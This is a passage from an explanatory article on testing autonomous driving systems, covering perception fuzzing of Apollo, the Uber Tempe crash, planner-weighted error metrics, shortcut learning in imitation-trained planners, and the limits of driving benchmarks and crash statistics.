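Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for perception errors that do change the outcome. They tested Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, on a simulated street in California.

The team started with ten scenes containing one obstacle each. A program then repeatedly added, removed, swapped, moved or turned obstacles, or changed their speeds. It kept the changes that activated new neurons in Apollo's detection networks or, in a separate set of runs, left more obstacles undetected. The team ran 1,200 five-second rounds, 300 with the camera alone, 300 with lidar alone and 600 with both. They picked out worrying scenes and ran those for up to 45 seconds.

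In the 300 neuron-guided rounds with both sensors, Apollo detected a median of 60% of obstacles. It typically detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. The bad outcomes were eight collisions, one needless stop and four drives that missed their destination. Pham and colleagues give the total as 11 rounds, although the counts listed here add up to 13.

Either way, about 1% of rounds ended badly, but this is a poor estimate of how often Apollo would fail on real roads. The program searched for situations likely to cause failures, which pushes the figure up. Most rounds also ended after five seconds, before a miss had much time to affect the outcome, which pushes it down. The simulated car also had no radar.

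Brief misses can add up. In one collision, Apollo first planned a path that took a pedestrian into account. It then failed to detect the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. Over four seconds it detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable half a second before impact, and the car braked too late.

A tracker that tolerates eight misses in a row, like the one in Salay and colleagues' example, might well have kept this pedestrian on the list, but it would also keep false objects there for longer.

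In another collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. Late detection was only part of the cause in the drives that missed their destination. Apollo detected a pedestrian late and slowed down, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, which took it off its route.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) notes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB text quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of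 blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

The software kept changing the label. Smart Cities Dive lists "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", although the NTSB text rules out "pedestrian". *Blind Spot*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking. Without a history of her positions, the software could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around an obstacle it had listed as stationary. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the swerve.

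No other safeguard masked the fault. Uber's developers had disabled the emergency braking and steering because these systems behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video.

At 40 miles per hour (17.9 m/s), the car would cover about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. Gentle braking at 1.6 m/s² from the first detection would have stopped it in time. With 1.2 seconds left, a car braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay would still have hit her at about 8 m/s. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

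If she had been standing still in the lane, the unstable label would have mattered much less, because a stationary object's past positions add little to its current one. A test that checked only for detection would have recorded her as detected for the full 5.6 seconds.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* to argue for weighting errors by their consequences.

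Philion and colleagues did so with a planner. They trained a network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so. They then ran it twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the detector's list o. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

PKL = Σ D(p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | o))

where p is the predicted probability of each position x, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and the sum runs over future moments. For example, suppose that the true objects give a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of driving on. If the detector's list gives the same chances, the divergence is zero, however many errors the list contains. If it gives 50% for each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

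The scene with the false pedestrians at the traffic light scored best in the test set, and the worst-scoring scene had a false object directly in front of the car. Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, in cases where PKL and a standard score disagreed. People sided with PKL 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

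*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights errors about each road user by how sensitive the car's plan is to that road user. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane errors together because one kind of error can make the other worse.

Li and Yang's more fundamental criticism is that PKL depends only on the resulting behaviour. If perception reports two false cones, one on each side of the car, the car may drive between them exactly as it would have done anyway, even though the planner has evaluated a hazard that does not exist. Their own measure uses the largest drop in ξ across all the alternatives, so it can detect this error and is better suited than PKL to finding correct actions with faulty reasons.

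Kaul and colleagues assess the severity of perception errors without using a planner. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and for a false object, how much speed the car would lose. One false object persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for concern.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the method decides which objects the self-driving car could hit. The main version ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical in one dataset were outside the self-driving car's path. The main version kept 98% of missed objects for scoring, while a stricter check kept 2%. Kaul and colleagues sensibly recommend their measures for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying that a self-driving car is safe.

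### Do harmless errors matter?

A perception error is harmless only for a particular planner in a particular set of scenes. Engineers still have a practical reason to ignore harmless errors, because they cannot fix everything, and a better score on distant parked cars may not make a detector safer.

Li and Yang show this with a car travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that its detector misses. For a comfort-oriented car that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the worst distance for a miss was 30 metres. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even with perfect detection. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres less to stop, so a miss at 20 metres could cause an avoidable collision. Li and Yang therefore warn against comparing scores from different planners.

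A faulty planner can make this much worse. If the planner ignores cyclists, as on Motional's test track, deleting every cyclist from the object list does not change the plan. A measure based on that planner would rate the loss of all cyclists as harmless until someone repaired the planner.

There is also some evidence that harmless errors are informative. Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving software and ran each on 36 simulated routes. They then checked how closely each detection measure correlated with driving quality, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

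| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (a standard driving benchmark) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two standard scores did better than the two based on the plan. One possible reason is that an error with no effect in one scene reveals a weakness that causes trouble in another, but the study did not test this. It also covered only one planner and did not include PKL or Li and Yang's measure, so it does not settle the dispute. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision did raise its correlation with collisions, to 0.955. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also avoids relying on a planner. It applies simple geometric checks to the detected boxes and validates them against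 collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

Engineers can reasonably use planner-weighted scores to decide what to fix first, while still recording the errors those scores leave out. They can then test whether those errors stay harmless. *EMPERROR* (2024) does this by modelling the mistakes a detector tends to make and searching for plausible ones that cause the planner to fail. A thorough search that finds no such failure is better evidence that an error is harmless than a test set in which the error happened to cause none.

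## How learned planners drive correctly from the wrong cue

A planner can receive a perfect list of objects and still react to the wrong one. Planners that learn by imitation are especially prone to such shortcuts, a problem that predates most of the self-driving industry.

### The network that steered by the grass

In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to follow roads. A person drove for about four minutes while the network learned to predict their steering from camera images, and then the network took over. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the network drove well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

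*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) explains how a network learned to steer largely by the grass beside a highway. The grass ran along the left side of the training road and appeared as a dark triangle in the top left corner of the image. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. The network gave the corners of the image a lot of weight and largely ignored the centre and bottom. It drove this way for about four miles, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers where the grass had been. On test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, its average steering error more than doubled.

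The obvious remedy is to train for longer and include some bridges, but Pomerleau doubted that this would be enough. Suppose the grass predicts the right steering with an error of 1 on ordinary road and 5 on bridges, while the lane markings give an error of 2 everywhere. If bridges make up 1% of the images, the average squared error is

0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 5² = 1.24

for the grass and 4 for the lane markings. A network that had to choose one cue would choose the grass until bridges made up more than 12.5% of the images. Real networks can combine cues, so the choice is less stark, but rare failures still count for little in an average.

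Pomerleau instead edited the training images. Three times out of four, a program changed the brightness of a patch or added a new one, usually near the top corners. This made the corners unreliable, so the network learned to use the line on the left of the lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width confused it. Ordinary random noise had made the steering worse, because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible.

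This remedy worked because Pomerleau already knew which part of the image to distrust. He acknowledged that it did not address cars directly ahead, which hide the middle of the image.

### Why imitation rewards shortcuts

The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, starts with recordings of what the car's inputs x were at each moment and what action a the human took. Training adjusts the planner π to minimise the average error

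(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(xᵢ), aᵢ)

where N is the number of recorded moments and ℓ measures how far the planner's action is from the human's. Any input that helps to predict the action lowers this error. The recordings do not mark which input the human was responding to, so a cause and a coincidence that predict equally well are worth the same.

Testing the planner on recordings it has not seen does little to reveal the fault. A human drove in those too, so the wrong cue usually still coincides with the correct action. The coincidence ends when the planner starts to drive, because its own actions then determine what it sees next.

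de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary car that has a brake indicator on its dashboard. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and an identical network sees only the road. In the recordings the indicator lights up whenever the human brakes, so the first network can match the human perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. The second has to learn about pedestrians. When the first network drives, the light is off, so it doesn't brake, so the light stays off.

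The network that receives more information therefore drives worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks also received the previous action, shown in the games as a number on the screen. These networks needed far more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better but scored lower when it played.

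Wang and colleagues tested two driving networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One received the car's own past positions and the other did not.

| Input | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied too much to be strong evidence by themselves, but the difference in distance is large. Choosing between these networks by prediction error would have meant picking the one that drove worse.

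### Finding the cause by intervening

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to try out different guesses about which inputs matter. With n inputs, each of which is either a cause or not, there are 2ⁿ possible guesses. They train a single network to handle all of them by randomly switching inputs off during training and telling the network which ones are off:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them item by item, so a zero in G removes the matching input.

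The next step is to find the best G. One way is to let the network act with different inputs switched off, record its total reward each time, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. The other is to find situations where the guesses disagree most and ask an expert what to do. In the brake-light example, one such situation is a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. A network that uses only the light would carry on and one that uses only the pedestrian would stop, so the expert's answer shows which input is the right one to use.

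In the two control tasks, the first method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In the games Pong and UpNDown, it did as well as a network that was never given the previous action. Questioning an expert also helped in the control tasks, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. It did not work in the Atari games.

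The method needs each input to represent one thing, and it performed worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one control task. They never tested it on driving, where running policies based on bad guesses would require a simulator.

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) object in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The number of guesses does grow that fast, but the regression scores each input separately, so it does not have to try every combination. The need for cleanly separated inputs looks like the bigger obstacle for a car with several cameras.

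### Repeating the last action

Driving is repetitive, so a driver's previous action is often the best predictor of the current one. In a minute of human driving recorded at 10 frames a second, with one stop, a planner that always repeats the human's previous action is wrong in only two of 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. That makes it more than 99.6% accurate. But when the planner drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

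A planner that repeats its last action drives correctly only until the situation calls for a different one. Researchers call such planners copycats. This shortcut can be hard to remove because the planner can get the same information from several inputs. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, found that a planner without access to the last command relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

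The training of ChauffeurNet, a well-known driving planner from 2019, randomly left out the car's past motion so that the network could not always depend on it. De Haan and colleagues tested this idea, known as dropout, on two control tasks and three Atari games. It helped in both control tasks, though clearly less than their own method, but in only one of the games, UpNDown. One likely reason is that dropout hides the past only during training, so the network can copy it again when it acts with all its inputs restored.

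Another remedy is to give more weight to the frames where the action changes. If each of the two changes in the example counted 100 times as much as an ordinary frame, the copycat's weighted error would rise from 0.3% to about 25%. Training would then strongly favour a model that uses cues that predict the change, although those cues could still be another shortcut.

Copying may be only part of the problem. *MOON* (2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings and found that a long visual history hurt their performance after they had gone wrong. Most of the harm remained when the history was replaced with copies of the current image or with noise, so the content of the history cannot have been the whole cause in those robots.

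### Staying stopped because the car is stopped

In the inertia problem, the wrong cue is the car's own speed. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames at zero speed, and in all but the last the right action is to stay put. A planner that receives the car's speed as input can learn that stopped cars stay stopped. It then waits correctly at the red light but keeps waiting when the light turns green.

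In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found that planners trained by imitation can drive correctly from the wrong cue. To address this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to learn visual cues for how fast the car should be going.

Samsami and colleagues measured inertia in CARLA, a driving simulator. They counted a drive as a failure if the car stayed almost still for at least 15 seconds before its time ran out. Their planner compresses the scene into 128 variables, tests which of them help to predict future speed, and sets the speed using only the two that passed. It reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier planners.

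The study measured both how often the planner got stuck and how often it hit cars. Either figure alone could be misleading, because a planner that accelerates more readily will get stuck less often and hit more cars. The weak point is the test for causes, called Granger causality, which checks whether the past values of one variable improve predictions of another. It identifies true causes only if the data include everything relevant; otherwise, a coincidence can pass as a cause.

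The speed input can also strongly influence a planner without stopping the car. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that when researchers fixed a model's speed input at zero, the model planned points very close together and crept forward as if it were just setting off.

### Following the car ahead through the lights

Drivers who stop for a red light at a busy junction usually stop behind another car. Suppose this is true of 80 of the 100 red-light stops in a set of recordings. A planner that copies the car ahead gets those 80 right, so only the other 20 train it to respond to the light. The shortcut fails when the planner's car is first in line, or when the car ahead runs the light or makes a legal turn on red. A queue hides this planning fault just as it hides a misread traffic light.

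On an empty road, a planner has no other cars to follow. Codevilla and colleagues tested their planners in a simulated town without traffic, where one crossed the lights on red 47% of the time. A version with 100 hours of training data did so 27% of the time. More data helped, but these results do not show whether the same planners had been following other cars in traffic.

Newer planners still run red lights. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two, LEAD and SimLingo, and found that most of their red-light violations happened in daytime. Poor visibility therefore probably does not explain most of the violations, but the finding does not show which cue the planners were using.

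One remedy is to remove the car ahead from some training examples. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, use training changes of this kind, which drop the leading vehicle or hide the self-driving car's own state. But if the human driver braked for the car ahead, deleting that car leaves a recorded stop with no reason for it.

Another approach is to reward the planner directly for obeying the light. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that receives the colour of the light and learns from rewards. Adding a red-light reward cut its violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of its benchmark scores fell, since the benchmark does not count running a red light. A team that selected planners by those scores would have rejected the version that ran fewer red lights.

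### Steering towards the route signal

A planner also needs directions, so many simulators provide a target point, which is a position further along the route. Target points usually lie in the correct lane, so a planner can correct small errors well by steering straight at the next one, even if it uses little information about the road.

How well this works depends on the distance to the point. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a straight line to a point 10 metres further along the lane strays at most 0.25 metres from the lane's centre. If the point is 30 metres along, the line strays up to 2.2 metres. A car two metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so it would leave the lane in the second case. An obstacle between the car and the point causes trouble at any distance.

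The model in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* followed an edited route even when it led in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. A planner should follow its route, but a sound one would give the road priority.

Other cues can override the route signal. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes a model that had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It waited for a gap and moved over correctly. Once the traffic cones around the obstacle left the camera's view, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane and often hit oncoming traffic. The cones seem to have been its only sign that the lane change was temporary. Giving it two target points instead of one did not improve its driving.

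### Training with more than the human's actions

The remedies so far mostly hide or reweight inputs. Others give the planner extra information about what should matter.

A driver's eyes are one source. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and 1,160 minutes of Atari games. They turned each person's gaze into a map of the image, bright where the person was looking, and added a term to the training error:

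L = L_BC + λ L_gaze

L_BC is the ordinary imitation error, L_gaze measures the difference between the gaze map and the network's activity map, and λ sets the weight of L_gaze. The finished planner doesn't need an eye tracker.

In CARLA, this improved the driving score over plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The paper's headline figure of 76% is easy to misread because it compares this gain with the next best method's. The evidence is fairly weak, since the test used one trained model per method and 40 randomly sampled routes.

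Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their gaze-based method is not designed to stop copying over time. It did well in Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen because players have no reason to look at that number, so it can be identified as irrelevant from their gaze. But a planner that sees a series of images can infer its previous action from the same places the driver looked at. Gaze also cannot separate two cues that a driver checks together, such as a traffic light and the car beneath it.

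Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the human's path. People drift within their lane out of habit or through small errors, and a planner that copies the drift may connect it with something irrelevant in the scene. Their training therefore uses the output of perception to replace points on the human's path with nearby points on the lane's centre line, teach the planner to choose a lane explicitly, and penalise paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

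The new planner achieved a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 routes, compared with 42.35 for VAD-Base, the planner it was modelled on. The share of routes completed successfully rose from 15% to 48.6%. The researchers also added the three changes one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking.

| Training | Average success in merging and overtaking |
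|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.9% |
| With centre lines | 25.4% |
| With centre lines and lane choice | 34.1% |
| With all three changes | 54.2% |
| All three changes, without imitation | 33.4% |

These are big improvements, and the last row is striking because that planner never learned to match the human's path. But its ride was much less comfortable, scoring 12.4 for comfort against VAD-Base's 46.0, and it still failed on more than half of the routes.

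Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better causal reasoning, but a driving score cannot establish this. The extra training targets would help a planner stay in its lane and avoid collisions even if it still used shortcuts. The planner also still receives a goal point, so it could rely on the route signal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can learn perception's mistakes, because perception now supplies the training targets.

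A third approach adjusts for the context in which people were driving. If people brake more in the rain, and puddles appear only in the rain, puddles will predict braking even if nobody brakes for a puddle. Comparing rainy scenes only with other rainy scenes would remove that correlation. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a version of this adjustment into training, using a learned dictionary of driving contexts. They report that it makes the planner more robust to biased data and noise.

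Guo and colleagues point out that if a misleading cue accompanies the action in every context, no method of this kind can distinguish it from a cause using recorded data alone. Somebody has to change the cue and see what happens, or bring in knowledge from outside the data.

### What current planners do

Recent work suggests that these problems remain in end-to-end planners, which learn the whole process of turning sensor data into a driving plan. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge. It notes that some models drive competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation commands, and that models trained with language may have learned new shortcuts from the language.

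Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, separated planning faults from perception faults in UniAD, an end-to-end model that crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones in turn. Nine scored higher than the original and seven scored lower. The best raised the overall score from 32.0 to 41.8.

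UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception. In one scenario, perception had detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but the learned planner kept going and hit it after four seconds. The hand-written planner drove around it.

So the planner had received the information it needed to avoid those 31 crashes. Look does not identify what the learned planner was responding to instead, and a shortcut is only one possibility. The cause of the other 151 crashes is harder to determine, because a different planner might have avoided some of them too. The hand-written planner did no better against cars that steered straight at it.

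Guo and colleagues looked for misleading cues in SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner. They removed detected road users from its input one at a time and measured how much the plan changed. They used a simple geometric rule, based on position, speed and type, to judge whether each road user could physically matter. They first tested the method on an artificial planner they had built to brake for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. About 95% of the objects the method flagged were shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts.

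In 81 real scenes, relevant road users had about 9.5 times as much influence on SparseDrive's plan as irrelevant ones. But in an average scene, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan by 4.8%, slightly more than the 4.6% for a typical relevant one.

That comparison makes the planner look worse than it is, because it compares the largest of several dozen values in each scene with an average. The geometric rule can also be wrong, such as when a parked car is about to pull out. Still, a planner with no shortcuts should hardly react when a truly irrelevant car disappears.

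Guo and colleagues then hid the suspicious road users from the planner while it ran. Its plans became slightly more stable, with the stability score rising from 0.887 to 0.896, but their average distance from the human's path grew slightly, from 0.89 metres to 0.96. The researchers take this small increase as a sign that distance from the human's path is a poor measure of whether a planner uses the right cues. It could also mean that some of the hidden road users mattered, and only a closed-loop test would show whether the car drives better without them.

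## What collision counts and driving scores miss, and what else to record

Most teams judge a planner by how close its path comes to a human's, how well it drives in simulation, how often a safety driver takes over and how often the car crashes. Each of these outcome measures catches some faults, but a planner that is right for the wrong reason can do well on all of them.

### Two failure rates behind one collision count

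With a backup brake, a car's collision rate c is the share of cyclists that the planner mishandles, p, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the backup fails, q:

c = p × q

Collision data reveal only c, and very different cars can have the same c.

| Car | Planner fails | Backup fails when needed | Collisions | Backup activations per 1,000 cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken planner, strong backup | Every time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
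| Decent planner, weak backup | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Driving further doesn't help tell the cars apart, because it only makes the estimate of c more precise. The cars look equally safe until something changes. For example, if darkness makes both backups fail half the time, the car with the broken planner hits one cyclist in two, and the other car hits one in 200.

Counting backup activations would distinguish them. Dividing activations by encounters gives p, and dividing collisions by activations gives q. This assumes that the backup brakes only when there is real danger, so someone also has to remove false alarms from the count.

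### What 23 clean tests can show

A small number of tests can't even pin down c. If the true collision rate is c, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a collision is (1 − c)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of c that makes this chance 5%. For the 23 tests that Kenny and colleagues report in their second round, it is

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 12.2%

A car that hit one cyclist in nine would still have about a 7% chance of completing 23 tests without a collision. It would take 2,995 collision-free tests to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in 1,000.

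Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, such as the lower speeds of the second round.

The planner's own fault was much easier to detect, because comparing a single stored path with the list of detected objects could have exposed it on the first test.

### Distance to the human path

Researchers often test planners on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. A standard score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

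In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network needs to see the road to score well. Their network, AD-MLP, uses no camera or lidar data. It receives 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on.

AD-MLP's paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a planner that uses cameras. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although nobody had hit anything.

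AD-MLP had one unfair advantage because its past positions came from a human driver. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed those positions and called the result Ego-MLP. They also added a check for paths that cross the edge of the road.

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
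| VAD-Base | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD-Base with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP (own motion and route command only) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Blank images reduced VAD-Base's object detection score to zero but changed its average distance from the human driver's path by only a few centimetres. When Li and colleagues instead kept the images and halved the speed given to the model, that average distance rose to 3.19 metres.

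One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Another is that the car's speed already reflects the human driver's reaction to the scene. A driver who has seen a pedestrian may already be slowing down when the test begins, so a planner can match the human by continuing to slow down, without detecting the pedestrian. The route command also reveals part of the human's future path. In AD-MLP's tests, it was "left" or "right" whenever the human moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

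Adding measures helps, but each misses some faults. UniAD has an optional step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users. This step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The road-edge check can also mislead, since VAD-Base did very well on it when its speed input was zero only because it planned to stay almost still.

Distance to the human path can still expose a badly wrong planner, especially in difficult scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested planners on a wider range of driving than nuScenes covers, and AD-MLP had both the largest path error and the worst closed-loop driving, with a success rate of 1%.

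### How newer benchmarks responded

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that excludes scenes in which a car could score above 80% by holding its speed and direction. This strategy scored 79% on the full data but 22% on the remaining scenes, while human drivers scored 95%.

NAVSIM also replaces distance to the human path with simulated consequences. The planner sees the scene once and commits to a four-second path. The simulator then moves the car along that path while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

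N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

where N stands for avoiding collisions, D for staying on the road, P for progress, T for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Hitting a pedestrian makes N zero, so the whole score is zero. A safe, comfortable path that makes only half the possible progress still scores 0.79, so excessive caution costs fairly little.

This largely defeated planners that use only speed and route, but not a blind planner that draws on earlier drives. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot. The modified planner can use the position of a crossing or the usual density of traffic, but it cannot see who is on the road now.

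For the closed-loop comparison, they used Bench2Drive and RealEngine, which adds road users to recorded scenes in some of its tests.

| Test | With cameras | Memories only | Own motion and route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
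| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner that could not see traffic scored 98.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.0 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found that when it stopped at a red light or a crossing, the car was usually already braking when the scene began. The memory gave the planner a reason to keep braking. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which avoids many conflicts over four seconds.

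The planners were probably not just memorising the test locations. After Pittsburgh was removed from the training data, the camera-based planner's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that planners with cameras respond to traffic, though none of this proves that they ignore it.

Bench2Drive is harder to pass without cameras because its routes last much longer than four seconds and each scenario starts with the car standing still, so a planner can't infer anything from its initial speed. But long routes alone are not enough. On another closed-loop benchmark, with drives of up to 56 seconds on mostly straight routes, the memory planner scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 with cameras. Adding new road users, as RealEngine does, seems more promising.

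### What a closed-loop score can hide

A closed-loop test catches drift and other faults that build up over time, but it still scores only what the car did. Without seeing any traffic, the memory planner completed 21 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes of one type in which another vehicle merges from a slip road. The planner always slowed down before the merge, whether or not another vehicle was merging.

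The score also mixes different kinds of failure. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that gets stuck halfway without committing an infraction. *WorkIng* (2026) found two planners with nearly equal driving scores in simulated roadworks, where making progress can conflict with safety, so the separate figures for completion and infractions are at least as important as the total.

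Comfort scores need particular care. Löwens and colleagues' planner with only motion and route information had the best comfort score of the three planners compared, 86.9, but successfully completed only 2.4% of its routes. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score depends mostly on implementation details and how the scorer divides up a drive. Huang and colleagues' planner improved its driving but scored badly for comfort, and this finding weakens the evidence that it gave a rough ride.

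A faster benchmark can still help to choose which planners to test in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. NAVSIM's collision component correlated at only 0.45 with Bench2Drive scores, perhaps because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. For distance to the human path, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures they list give about −0.14, and both values are too weak to be useful. Even a perfect correlation between two driving scores would not show why a planner drove as it did.

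### Counting takeovers

During road tests, companies often count disengagements, which are moments when the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. Drivers often act before a backup would, so takeovers can reveal faults that collision counts miss.

The count depends heavily on the driver, though. Someone who trusts the backup may wait for it to act, while a nervous driver takes over unnecessarily. On Motional's track, the car always stopped for the cyclist in the first round, so the driver had no obvious reason to intervene. Firms' counts are also hard to compare because their routes and policies differ.

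A takeover is more informative if engineers replay it to see what the planner would have done, as Heim and colleagues did with Urban Driver. Once a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, the company needs another warning sign.

### The case for counting crashes

People ultimately want to prevent injuries, and a crash record counts them whatever their cause, including causes no engineer thought to test. A planner that has an obvious internal fault but never hurts anyone may matter less than one that looks sound internally but injures people.

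A crash record can be very persuasive once it covers enough driving. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58.

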